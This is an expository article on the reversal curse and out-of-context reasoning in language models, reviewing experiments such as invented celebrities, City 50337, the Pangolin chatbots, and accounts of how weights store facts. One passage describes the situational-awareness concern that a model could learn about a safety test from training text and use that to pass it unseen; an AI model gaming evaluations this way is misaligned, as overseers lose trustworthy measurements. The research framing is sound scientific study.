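# The reversal curse and out-of-context reasoning: what they show about how language models store knowledge

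## How a language model stores a fact and how that is tested

The reversal curse and out-of-context reasoning are two findings about what a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, retains from its training text. The reversal curse is that a model whose training text contains only "A is B" often cannot supply A when asked about B. Yet models sometimes combine information from separate documents to reach conclusions that no training document states. This is called out-of-context reasoning, and it seems hard to reconcile with the reversal curse.

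*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on documents that gave distances between well-known cities and a place called only "City 50337". The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris. An account of how models store knowledge has to explain both GPT-4's failure to reverse a fact it had and GPT-3.5's ability to infer one it was never given.

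### What training leaves in the model

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In next-token training, a program compares the model's prediction at each position in a document with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that token more probable after the tokens before it. The weights are the numbers that determine what the model computes. The largest version of GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model used in several of the early experiments, has 175 billion of them. Training on a document changes the model only through these small adjustments, with no separate step for storing facts, so anything the model can later do with the document's content depends on them.

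Pretraining is the long first round of this process, on a very large and varied body of text. Fine-tuning is a later round on a small, chosen dataset. Experimenters mostly add test facts by fine-tuning, because pretraining a large model again for each test would cost too much.

A trained model can draw on both its weights and its context window, which is the text it is processing at that moment. Berglund and colleagues put statements of the form "A is B" directly into GPT-3's context and asked for the reverse. Across four sizes of the model and both orders of statement, accuracy was 100% in every case but one, where it was about 97%. GPT-3 can therefore reverse a fact given in its context, but it fails to reverse one that is only in its weights.

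### Forward and reverse questions

The experiments divide a fact into a source, a relation and a target, where the source is the item the training text names first. In "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", an invented example from *The Reversal Curse*, the source is Uriah Hawthorne, the relation is "is the composer of", and the target is *Abyssal Melodies*. A forward question gives the source and asks for the target ("What did Uriah Hawthorne compose?"), and a reverse question does the opposite ("Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?"). These labels depend only on the wording of the training text, so the second question would be the forward one if the text read "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne".

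The reversal curse is a model's failure to answer the reverse question about a fact when it was trained only on the forward statement. This condition matters because pretraining text often states a fact in both orders, and a model trained on both can answer both questions without reversing anything.

In what sense is this an error? The obvious answer is logical: if A is identical to B, then B is identical to A. Berglund and colleagues concede that this simplifies matters, since next-token training rewards a model for predicting what people write, and a model could in principle have drawn the inference without its answers showing it. Their better argument concerns the text. People vary the order of their sentences, so a document collection that contains "A is B" is more likely than chance to contain "B is A" as well. Write *n* for a name and *d* for the description that belongs to it, and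 let *n′* and *d′* be a name and a description paired at random. Given that "*n* is *d*" occurs in the collection, the claim is that

P("*d* is *n*") > P("*d′* is *n′*").

A model that had learned this regularity would assign a higher probability to the reversed sentence after training on the original. By this standard, the model misses a pattern in its training data. That is a more telling criticism than bad logic, because the model's whole training consists of finding such patterns.

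### Invented facts and two ways of scoring

The Tom Cruise example is weak evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text put the mother's name first. OpenAI may also have fine-tuned GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals. Synthetic facts remove both problems. An invented person such as Uriah Hawthorne was not in the model's pretraining data, and the experimenter decides which documents mention him and in which order.

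*Connecting the Dots* uses blank labels for the same reason. A name such as "City 50337" gives no hint of which city it is, and Treutlein and colleagues also added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures memorized in pretraining. These controls make the tests less realistic. A few thousand short, uniform sentences do not closely resemble pretraining data, and a model might treat obviously manufactured facts differently from ordinary ones.

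The simplest way to score the answers is exact match, which checks whether the model's most probable answer is the correct string of words. This is stricter for long descriptions than for names, because a correct description in different words counts as wrong. Exact match also misses partial learning. If training raised the probability of the right name from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model would have learned something about the reverse direction, but its exact-match score would still be zero.

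Likelihood scoring tests for that hidden progress. The experimenter gives the model the description and compares the probability it assigns to the right name with the probability it assigns to a name picked at random from the same dataset. The comparison name has to come from the dataset because fine-tuning on thirty invented names could make all thirty more probable in any setting. Only an advantage over the other names is evidence that the model has linked this name to this description. The strong form of the reversal curse is the claim that, given the description *d*, the right name *n* is no more probable than the random name *n*ᵣ, or P(*n* | *d*) ≤ P(*n*ᵣ | *d*).

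Tests of out-of-context reasoning need a similar control, but to avoid overestimating what a model knows rather than underestimating it. A model that answered "Paris" to every question about an unnamed city would appear to have identified City 50337 as Paris. *Connecting the Dots* therefore usually uses a baseline that keeps the correct answer but changes the question, measuring how probable "Paris" is when the prompt asks about a different label. The untrained model would be an easier baseline to beat because it often refuses to answer such questions, which makes its score artificially low.

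### Out-of-context reasoning

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a short primer by one of the researchers behind both findings, defines OOCR as a model reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window. The premises are not in the prompt, and the model does not write out intermediate steps before answering.

One form of out-of-context reasoning is deductive. Evans's example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" without writing out any steps has presumably combined two facts, her birth in 1989 and the winner of the 1989 prize. This is called a two-hop question, and the year 1989 is its bridge entity, which connects the two facts but doesn't appear in the question. If the model first writes "Taylor Swift was born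 in 1989", the same answer no longer counts as out-of-context reasoning, because the bridge entity is now in the context.

The other form is inductive, as in the City 50337 example. Treutlein and colleagues define it in terms of a hidden value *z*, a set of training documents *D* that each give indirect evidence of *z*, and a set of test questions *Q* that the model can answer well only if it has learned *z*. In the example, *z* is the city's identity, *D* contains the distances, and *Q* includes questions such as which food is common there. The questions must differ in kind from the documents, so predicting another distance would not be enough.

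The two forms may also differ in when the reasoning happens. For the Nobel question, Evans assumes it happens in the forward pass, a single run of the network from the prompt to the probabilities for the next token. In some inductive cases, part of the reasoning could happen during training, as the weights come to encode a compact way to predict many documents at once. Evans adds that researchers often do not know for sure whether a model reasoned or had memorized the answer, so they look for questions that are very unlikely to have appeared anywhere.

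### Where the term comes from

The phrase "out-of-context" entered this literature through a workshop paper, *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023), which contrasted the effect it reported with in-context learning. A longer version, *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023), describes the experiment. The researchers replaced each name in questions about famous people with a random string, so that a question might ask when "xyz" was born. Separate training documents defined the strings with text such as "Define xyz Cleopatra". No definition shared a document with a question, yet models answered new questions about a string better when the training set contained a consistent definition of it.

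The effect depended on word order. It vanished when a definition put the person before the string, as in "Cleopatra xyz", and the model had to name the person the string stood for. Krasheninnikov and colleagues linked this to the reversal curse, which other groups were reporting at about the same time.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues borrowed the term in *Taken out of context* (2023) and, by Evans's account, were the first to define out-of-context reasoning. They were interested in situational awareness, a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to recognize whether it is being tested. A model could learn about a safety test from a description in its training text and use that description to pass, and nothing in the prompt would reveal that it had done so. They wanted a small part of situational awareness that they could measure.

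### The Pangolin experiment

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, each with its own task. For example, Pangolin replies in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Raccoon gives antonyms, and Quokka answers everything with the same fixed sentence. The training data included no examples of any of the chatbots doing its task. The test prompt then named a chatbot and asked it a question, such as asking Pangolin in English about the weather. To score, the model had to behave as the description said.

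GPT-3 failed the test when it was fine-tuned on one sentence per chatbot, repeated 300 times. Its accuracy was at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the experimenters attribute the difference to noise in the marking. When they replaced the repetitions with 300 different paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. Adding worked examples for three chatbots outside the test raised it to 37% with the standard prompt. Repetition had stored the sentence in the weights, but the model needed varied wording to be able to use it. Acting on a description was also harder than recalling it, since even the smallest models could learn to state what a chatbot did.

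Later papers usually illustrate the result with Pangolin. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang et al., 2025), for example, describes a model that learned that Pangolin speaks German and then responded in German. But in the condition where GPT-3 averaged 37%, it scored zero on Pangolin's task of replying in German. It produced Quokka's fixed sentence every time and got most of the antonyms and calling codes right.

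The German task did work in a harder version, where the prompt referred to the chatbot only by a description such as "Latent's AI assistant", and a separate set of training documents stated that the company Latent had released Pangolin. The model had to connect Latent to Pangolin and Pangolin to German, with neither Pangolin nor German in the prompt. The best average over all tasks was just 9%, from Meta's open model LLaMA-13B. With one particular wording of the prompt, however, GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the questions. That is hard to explain unless the models combined information from both sets of documents, but the success is fragile, since most of the other tasks stayed close to zero.

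A follow-up experiment is more convincing because it had a proper control. The experimenters fine-tuned two copies of a smaller LLaMA model on the chatbot documents, but left every description of Pangolin out of one copy's data. They then trained both by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn a reward. The prompt asked Pangolin for a film review. A positive review earned a small reward, and an answer in German earned one about ten times larger, though nothing in the prompt suggested using German. After 500 steps, the copy trained on the Pangolin descriptions answered in German 88% of the time. The other copy never received the larger reward.

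The reversal curse came out of the same project. *Taken out of context* lists as one of its limitations that a model fine-tuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not predict his name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". Berglund and colleagues named this the "Curse of Reversal" and wrote a separate paper about it, *The Reversal Curse*. Both papers came out in September 2023.

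### Broader and narrower definitions

Papers differ on how much "out-of-context reasoning" covers. *Taken out of context* (2023) defines it broadly, as any case where a training document influences a model's output and the link between the document and the prompt is not obvious. The paper acknowledges that nearly all reasoning by language models fits this definition to some degree. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) is even looser, describing the original idea as the recall of specific training facts that are absent from the context. Under that description, recalling the name of Tom Cruise's mother would count, even though it requires no inference.

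Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, define out-of-context reasoning as deducing implications by associating concepts, including those with no causal link, so both true and false conclusions count. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) adds a form in which the model infers the best explanation for evidence. After learning descriptions of fictitious chatbots, GPT-4o could infer which of them had produced a set of sample replies, but the smaller GPT-4o mini could not.

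Evans's definition is narrower than most of these because it requires a conclusion that takes some reasoning to reach. It is unclear whether the reversal curse fits, since reversing "A is B" takes one premise and one step, which a person would hardly call reasoning. Evans still lists the curse as a fundamental limitation in OOCR. That seems right, because the model has to infer the answer from a premise that is in its weights but not in the prompt. Counting the curse as OOCR sharpens the contrast with City 50337, where the model had to draw on thousands of documents and still identified the city as Paris.

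## Three accounts of what is stored and what each predicts

Researchers describe what a model's weights store in three main ways. In the lookup-table account, the weights hold separate entries, each retrieved by a cue like the one in the training text. In the compressor account, they hold whatever shortens the description of the training text, including general patterns where those save space. In the world-model account, they hold a structured representation of things and their relations, which the model can use for many kinds of question. The reversal curse seems to support the lookup-table account, and City 50337 seems to support the world-model account, though all three have more support than this suggests. Each account's predictions also depend on details that its name leaves out.

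### Facts as keys and values

Part of the network has the form of a lookup table. GPT-3 and the other models in these experiments are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At every token, the model holds a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text up to that point, and each layer updates it in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward layer transforms the vector at each position separately. Feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, or weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) argued in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that these layers work as a memory.

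Leaving out constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

FF(*x*) = *f*(*x* · *K*ᵀ) · *V*.

Here *x* is the incoming vector, and *K* and *V* are matrices of weights. Each row of *K* is a key, and the matching row of *V* is its value. The layer multiplies *x* by every key, which produces a high score when the text fits the pattern that key responds to. The function *f* replaces negative scores with zero, so keys that don't match add nothing to the output. The layer then multiplies each value by its key's score and adds up the results. When the text matches a key, that key's value can make particular next tokens more probable.

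Geva and colleagues tested this reading on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a text ending in the word "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers more often responded to a topic, such as television shows.

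The evidence about values is weaker. For up to 3.5% of values in the upper layers, the top-ranked token was the one that followed the training text best matching the value's key. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but leaves most values unexplained, and the rate in the lower layers was close to zero. A typical input also activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it. A layer's output is therefore usually a blend of memories, unlike a lookup in a table with one entry per fact. The key-value reading has lasted despite this, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes feed-forward layers as a possible module for retrieving knowledge.

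### Editing a fact in one direction

If facts sit in these layers, a researcher should be able to find one and change it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried both with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. To find a fact, they ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of". In the first run, they recorded all the internal vectors. In the second, they added noise to the subject, "The Space Needle", which tended to make the model get the answer wrong. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one recorded vector. If the model then got the answer right, that vector carried information it needed.

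Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward layers mattered more than attention at this position. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as soon as the model has processed its name.

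Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one weight matrix *W* in a feed-forward layer as a memory that returns a value *v* when multiplied by a key *k*. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method computes a key *k*\* from the model's activity on the words "Space Needle" and searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then replaces *W* with the matrix *Ŵ* that solves

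minimize ‖*ŴK* − *V*‖ subject to *Ŵk*\* = *v*\*,

where *K* and *V* now stand for the keys and values already in the memory. The condition inserts the new fact, and the minimization disturbs the old ones as little as possible.

On a test set of deliberately false facts, the edited model gave a higher probability to the new answer than to the original in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. Its accuracy on facts about similar subjects, which the edit should not have changed, fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%. An edit can also change related claims. After Meng and colleagues inserted the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model generated text saying he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

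The edits do not spread to the reverse statement. Meng and colleagues report that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Berglund and colleagues cite this result, along with work by Geva and colleagues, as circumstantial evidence for the reversal curse. It is only circumstantial because ROME is designed to store the new fact under the subject's key, so there is no reason to expect an entry under the object's name. The result shows that a model can hold a fact in one direction only, but not that ordinary training leaves facts in that state.

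### Approximate retrieval

Some researchers apply the idea of retrieval to the whole model. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that language models perform "a form of universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone put into it, a language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word. In his view, this explains both the models' apparent creativity and their false statements, because they mix pieces of what they have learned, with no guarantee of reproducing any of them exactly.

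His main evidence comes from planning. GPT-4 solved about 30% of problems in Blocks World, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks. When his group replaced the names of the objects and actions with unfamiliar ones, GPT-4's performance collapsed, although the change didn't affect ordinary planning programs. The puzzle's structure was the same, so GPT-4 must have relied heavily on the familiar words. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and planning differs from recalling facts. But a reverse question is a similar test, because it keeps the content of a fact and removes the cue that came first in training.

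Chollet, in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, extends the database idea much further. He calls a language model "a continuous, interpolative kind of database" that holds small programs as well as facts. It can return points that lie between stored entries, so a user can get out much more than training put in. This version is hard to refute, because if interpolation can produce new conclusions, perhaps it could also produce "Paris" for City 50337. Chollet presents the database as one useful mental model among several, which seems fair.

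The strict version makes clearer predictions. Training on "A is B" creates an entry that can be retrieved with A but not with B, so when the model answers the reverse question, the correct name should be no more probable than a random one. The prediction for two-hop questions is less obvious. A transformer could do one lookup in an early layer and use the result as the key for another in a later layer. For the Nobel question, the first lookup would return 1989 and the second the winner. This would fail whenever the second fact was available only in layers that the computation had already passed. The model should also be unable to recover structure that no document states, because that structure has no entry.

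### Why prediction is compression

The compressor account starts from a mathematical fact about next-token training. Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same language model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. The best strategy is to use short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. An ideal code spends −log₂ *p* bits on a token to which the model gave probability *p*. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 costs ten. For a text of *n* tokens, the total is

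Σᵢ −log₂ *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁).

Next-token training minimizes this same sum, apart from the choice of units. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues therefore write in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that "current language model training protocols use a maximum-compression objective".

Arithmetic coding achieves almost exactly this length in practice. In an example from Delétang and colleagues, the sender transmits the letters AIXI, starting with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the sender keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. After an A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, so the sender keeps 60% of that interval, from 0.09 to 0.36. Each further letter narrows the interval, and its final width is the product of all the probabilities. The sender then transmits a binary number that identifies the final interval. A wide interval needs few digits, so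 good predictions give short codes. The receiver runs the same model and retraces the steps to recover the letters.

Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, Meta's open model with seven billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs better than PNG, an image format. These figures exclude the model itself, which is also needed to decompress the data. With Llama 2's weights included, the total is about fourteen times the size of the original text.

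This second figure matters for claims about what a model stores because a complete description of a body of text includes both the model and the text as encoded with the model's help. Next-token training shortens only the encoded text, and its objective doesn't include the model's size. A giant lookup table that assigned high probabilities to its training text would also be a good compressor by that measure. The equivalence between prediction and compression therefore can't show by itself that a model stores patterns instead of separate entries. The account also needs the premise that the weights have too little room to hold everything separately.

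### How many bits a parameter holds

Two groups have measured how much information a model's weights can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each fact consisted of a name, an attribute and a randomly chosen value, so they could calculate how much information the dataset contained. A birth date, for example, was one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits. They then used the models' accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits the weights had to hold.

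Models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter when training had presented each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit after 100 presentations. At the higher rate, a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Models without any feed-forward layers stored nearly as much per parameter. This is a problem for tying the lookup-table account to the feed-forward mechanism that Geva and colleagues described, since a transformer can evidently store facts without it.

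Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization using random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. They defined the amount a model has memorized about a text as the number of bits saved in describing the text when the trained model is available, compared with using a general reference model alone. By this measure, GPT-style models held about 3.6 bits per parameter.

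The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on the setup, but only the order of magnitude matters here. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of two to four bits, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits for a different family of transformers trained on random labels. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with eight billion parameters and about seven terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of the text's size. Even if the text compressed to a tenth of its size, it would still be about 200 times too large, so the model has to leave out most of the detail or replace it with something more general.

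Morris and colleagues saw signs of this replacement when they trained models on real text. The models memorized individual texts until they reached capacity. As the dataset grew beyond that point, they memorized less about each text and relied more on reusable patterns. This is probably the best evidence that the compressor account describes what models store, not only what training rewards.

On the compression account, a model should learn to reverse facts only where its training text often contains both orders and storing each direction separately would take too much space. An efficient code would store each pairing of a name and a description once and use it in both directions, but the saving can be very small. One of the fine-tuning sets of Berglund and colleagues has thirty invented people. Recording which of thirty descriptions belongs to which of thirty names takes log₂(30!) bits,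 or about 108. Storing the pairings again for the reverse direction would take another 108 bits, which is negligible for a model of GPT-3's size. And if the training text contains only forward statements, the ability to reverse them doesn't help compress that text at all.

Similar conditions apply to two-hop questions. Chaining two facts takes less storage than keeping every combined answer, but the saving matters only if combined answers appear in the training text often enough to be worth predicting. The account is more convincing for unstated structure. If one hidden value, such as the identity of a city, makes thousands of documents more predictable, a good compressor should find it. That would fit Evans's suggestion that some inductive reasoning happens during training.

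### Maps and game boards

The world-model account has the most literal evidence. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2. They wanted to determine whether language models learn a mass of correlations or "more compact, coherent, and interpretable models" of the process that produced their training text.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran almost 40,000 place names through Llama 2 models and recorded the internal vectors at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum that turns each vector into a latitude and a longitude, and tested it on places not used in the fitting. For the largest model, the probe's *R*² was 0.91, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. It was 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.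 Probes also worked for time, with an *R*² of 0.84 for the year in which a historical figure died.

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a serious objection to their own result. The model might store only a country label for each place, while the probe learns each country's coordinates. The probe's output would then look like a map even though the coordinates came from the probe. To check this, they fitted probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so chance is 0.5. For the largest model, leaving the country out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction relative to other places but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the map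 is in the model, and they do not claim to rule out a more elaborate system of labels.

Othello-GPT is a cleaner case, because its world is only a game board. As Gurnee and Tegmark recount, Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict moves in Othello and found that its internal vectors represented the state of the game. Nanda and colleagues then showed that a linear probe could read this state. The input was a sequence of moves, so the model had to compute the positions of the pieces itself. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites work arguing that the board probes are causally connected to the model's behavior, but also an analysis that found Othello-GPT's world model to be fragmented.

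If a model with such a representation stored the relation between two things as a link, it could follow the link from either end. Berglund and colleagues note that a traditional knowledge graph respects this symmetry. The model should then answer reverse questions about as easily as forward ones and be able to chain most pairs of facts it has. It should also infer unstated structure and use it for questions unlike those in training. But the map evidence does not establish links of this kind, because the probes always start from a name and read off a location. A model could have an accurate location for every name and still be subject to the reversal curse, unable to supply the name when given the location.

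### Tests of coherence

A probe shows that information is present, but a world model should also behave consistently. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues devised tests for worlds with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a street map or a game. If two routes lead to the same junction, the same turns are possible from there, so a model with a coherent map should treat the routes alike. Vafa and colleagues call this sequence compression. If two routes lead to different junctions, the model should distinguish between them, which they call sequence distinction.

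Models that performed well by ordinary standards did poorly on these tests. A model could give working directions for taxi rides even though the map implied by its outputs was incoherent, and its directions became unreliable when the route required a detour. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) concludes more generally that a model can predict the next step well without having the right states. The taxi result shows that success on the task a model was trained for is poor evidence of a map that would work for other tasks. The model may still have had more than a list of routes, because a flawed map can also produce working directions.

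### Where the accounts overlap

The three accounts have distinct names but are harder to tell apart in a real network. A lookup table already generalizes if its keys respond to topics instead of exact words, and the upper layers that Geva and colleagues studied contain many such keys. According to The Decoder's *Prompt engineering in LLMs is finding the right vector program*, Chollet regards the programs in his database as a by-product of language compression. Gurnee and Tegmark likewise say that language models may learn world models while compressing their data.

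Compression might lead a model to store a map because coordinates can take less space than a table of distances. A thousand cities have 499,500 distances between them, and a table would need a separate entry for each. The latitude and longitude of every city, 2,000 numbers in all, are enough to calculate every distance. Storing coordinates takes less space if the model's training text mentions enough of these distances, but a table is smaller if the text mentions only a handful. The same model could therefore have a map of well-known cities and little more than a list of facts about obscure composers.

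Many results don't help us choose between the three accounts, because the accounts overlap in what they predict. All three predict correct answers to forward questions and can accommodate paraphrases. They are also compatible with good compression and, with some effort, with a successful probe.

More useful experiments change the training data and check whether the model's abilities change with it. For reversal, an experimenter could train a model on one set of facts in the forward direction only and a second set in both directions. Training on the second set wouldn't help a strict lookup table reverse the first. It might help a compressor, if the second set were large enough to make reversal worth learning. A world model should be able to reverse the first set without it. For two-hop questions, the two facts must never appear in the same document, since a model could otherwise have stored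 the combined answer. It would also help to test whether success depends on which layers supply each fact, as it would if the model chained lookups. For unstated structure, questions unlike the training documents could separate the accounts, as detours did for the taxi model. A world model should be able to answer them, while a compressor might learn only as much structure as its training text required.

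The table shows what the strict form of each account predicts for facts that the model has learned well enough to answer forward questions.

| Test | Lookup table | Compressor | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse question after forward-only training | No better than chance, because B retrieves no entry | Better than chance only if reversing facts would have shortened the training text | About as good as the forward question |
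| Two-hop question with the facts in separate documents | Succeeds only if a later layer can look up the second fact | Succeeds if the training text made chaining worthwhile | Succeeds for most pairs of facts |
| Structure that no document states | Absent, because no document supplied an entry | Present if it makes many documents more predictable | Present, and usable for new kinds of question |

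## The invented celebrities: trained on "A is B", asked for A

The lookup-table and world-model accounts make opposite predictions about reverse questions. To test them, Berglund and colleagues in *The Reversal Curse* fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, gave some of those facts in only one order, and then asked about them in the other.

### Thirty facts in each order

GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Berglund and colleagues intended each description to fit only one person. They randomly divided the facts into three subsets of 30. Documents in the name-first subset always put the name before the description, and those in the description-first subset did the opposite. The third subset gave each fact in both orders, though in separate documents. The researchers used this subset only for training, hoping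 the model would learn that such facts can appear in either order.

Every document was a short sentence about one person. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings for each order used, and rewording never changed the order. The two one-order subsets therefore had 900 documents each and the both-orders subset had 1,800, for a total of 3,600.

Berglund and colleagues then tested the one-order facts with wordings absent from the training data. Some prompts were questions, and others were unfinished sentences that gave a description and left out the name. They scored the answers by exact match. The table shows the results for the largest GPT-3, averaged over several training runs.

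| Order in the training documents | Forward question | Reverse question |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The forward score for name-first facts is lower partly because it is difficult to reproduce a whole description word for word. The reverse scores are even lower than the 3.3% or so expected from picking at random among a subset's 30 names. The names in the name-first subset never followed a description in training, while other invented names did, so the model was more likely to produce those. It probably hadn't learned to avoid the correct names.

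### The correct name against a random name

A model that scores zero could still have learned a weak link from the description to the name, which the likelihood test is meant to detect. Comparing the correct name with a random invented one also accounts for any general tendency to avoid unfamiliar names, since that would make both names less probable.

For each of the 30 name-first facts, Berglund and colleagues gave the model the description in ten prompts. They averaged the log-probability of the correct name across these prompts, then did the same for a randomly chosen wrong name. Log-probabilities are negative, and a value closer to zero means the name is more probable. They repeated the comparison for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each. The table gives four of the twelve results, with the *p*-value for a difference between the two averages.

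| GPT-3 parameters | Correct name | Random name | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −10.69 | −10.54 | 0.77 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.20 | −9.26 | 0.07 |
| 175 billion | −10.47 | −10.28 | 0.81 |
| 175 billion | −10.87 | −11.15 | 0.62 |

In the third row, the correct name had a probability of roughly one in 35,000 and the random name one in 29,000. None of the twelve runs showed a statistically significant difference at the usual 0.05 threshold, and neither did a second test that compared the whole distributions. The random name was slightly more probable in eleven of the runs, but all the runs used the same 30 facts, so a chance effect of the choice of comparison names could explain this.

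The test could have missed a very small effect. In the second row, a difference of 0.94, or a factor of about 2.6, fell just short of significance. But training in the forward direction had a far larger effect, making the correct name the model's top answer for almost all of the description-first facts. Any link GPT-3 may have had from description to name for the name-first facts was tiny by comparison.

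### Attempts to make reversal work

Berglund and colleagues tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3 and another 12 on Meta's Llama-7b, looking for one that would teach the model to reverse the facts it was trained on. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero with all of them. Model size made no difference either, even though the largest GPT-3 has 500 times as many parameters as the smallest.

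A larger dataset didn't help. With 100 facts per subset and 100 wordings of each fact, 40,000 documents in total, the smallest GPT-3 correctly answered 99.9% of forward questions about the description-first facts and none of the reverse ones. It also scored zero on reversing the name-first facts, but that is less informative because its forward score on them was only 9.8%. Berglund and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and trains vectors placed before the prompt. After training on 30 wordings of the fact about Daphne Barrington, Llama-7b predicted her name no better from her own description than from somebody else's.

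GPT-3 was trained on facts about 30 of the invented celebrities in both orders, and its pretraining text presumably contained many more such examples, but it did not apply the pattern to the other celebrities. This failure matters most for the three accounts of storage. It counts against a strict world model, which shouldn't have needed the examples at all. A compressor could still have behaved this way if 30 people were too few to make a rule for reversing facts worth learning.

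### Reversed instructions

In another experiment in the paper, Berglund and colleagues gave the models many more examples to learn from. They wrote 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as a question about a favorite childhood book with the answer *Charlotte's Web*, and turned them into instructions in two ways. Question-first instructions told the model to answer a certain question with a certain answer, while answer-first instructions told it to give a certain answer when it saw a certain question.

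For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed directly by its answer. The test used the other 100 questions, for which the training data contained only the instructions. Separate copies of Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters were trained on each version. All three sizes scored above 80% after question-first training and below 7% after answer-first training. The few correct answers after answer-first training were probably luck. The answers were related in meaning to the questions, so a model could sometimes be right by choosing a plausible answer from its training data.

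The answer-first dataset contained 1,000 demonstrations of reversal, because each instruction put the answer before the question and the matching quiz item put the question first. A model that connected the two could have used the instructions to predict the quiz answers, and then the answers to the 100 test questions. The Llama models seem to have memorized the quiz answers instead. This is harder to explain with the compressor account than the result for the 30 celebrities, but it doesn't refute the account. Recording which of 1,000 answers belongs to which question takes only about 8,500 bits, so a model with billions of parameters would have gained little by saving the space.

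The experiment also shows that the problem is not specific to sentences containing "is".

### When the fact or the answer is in the prompt

GPT-3 reversed facts almost perfectly when they were in its context, which rules out some simple explanations. When the prompt also included three solved examples, even the smallest version could follow this kind of question and identify a person from a description.

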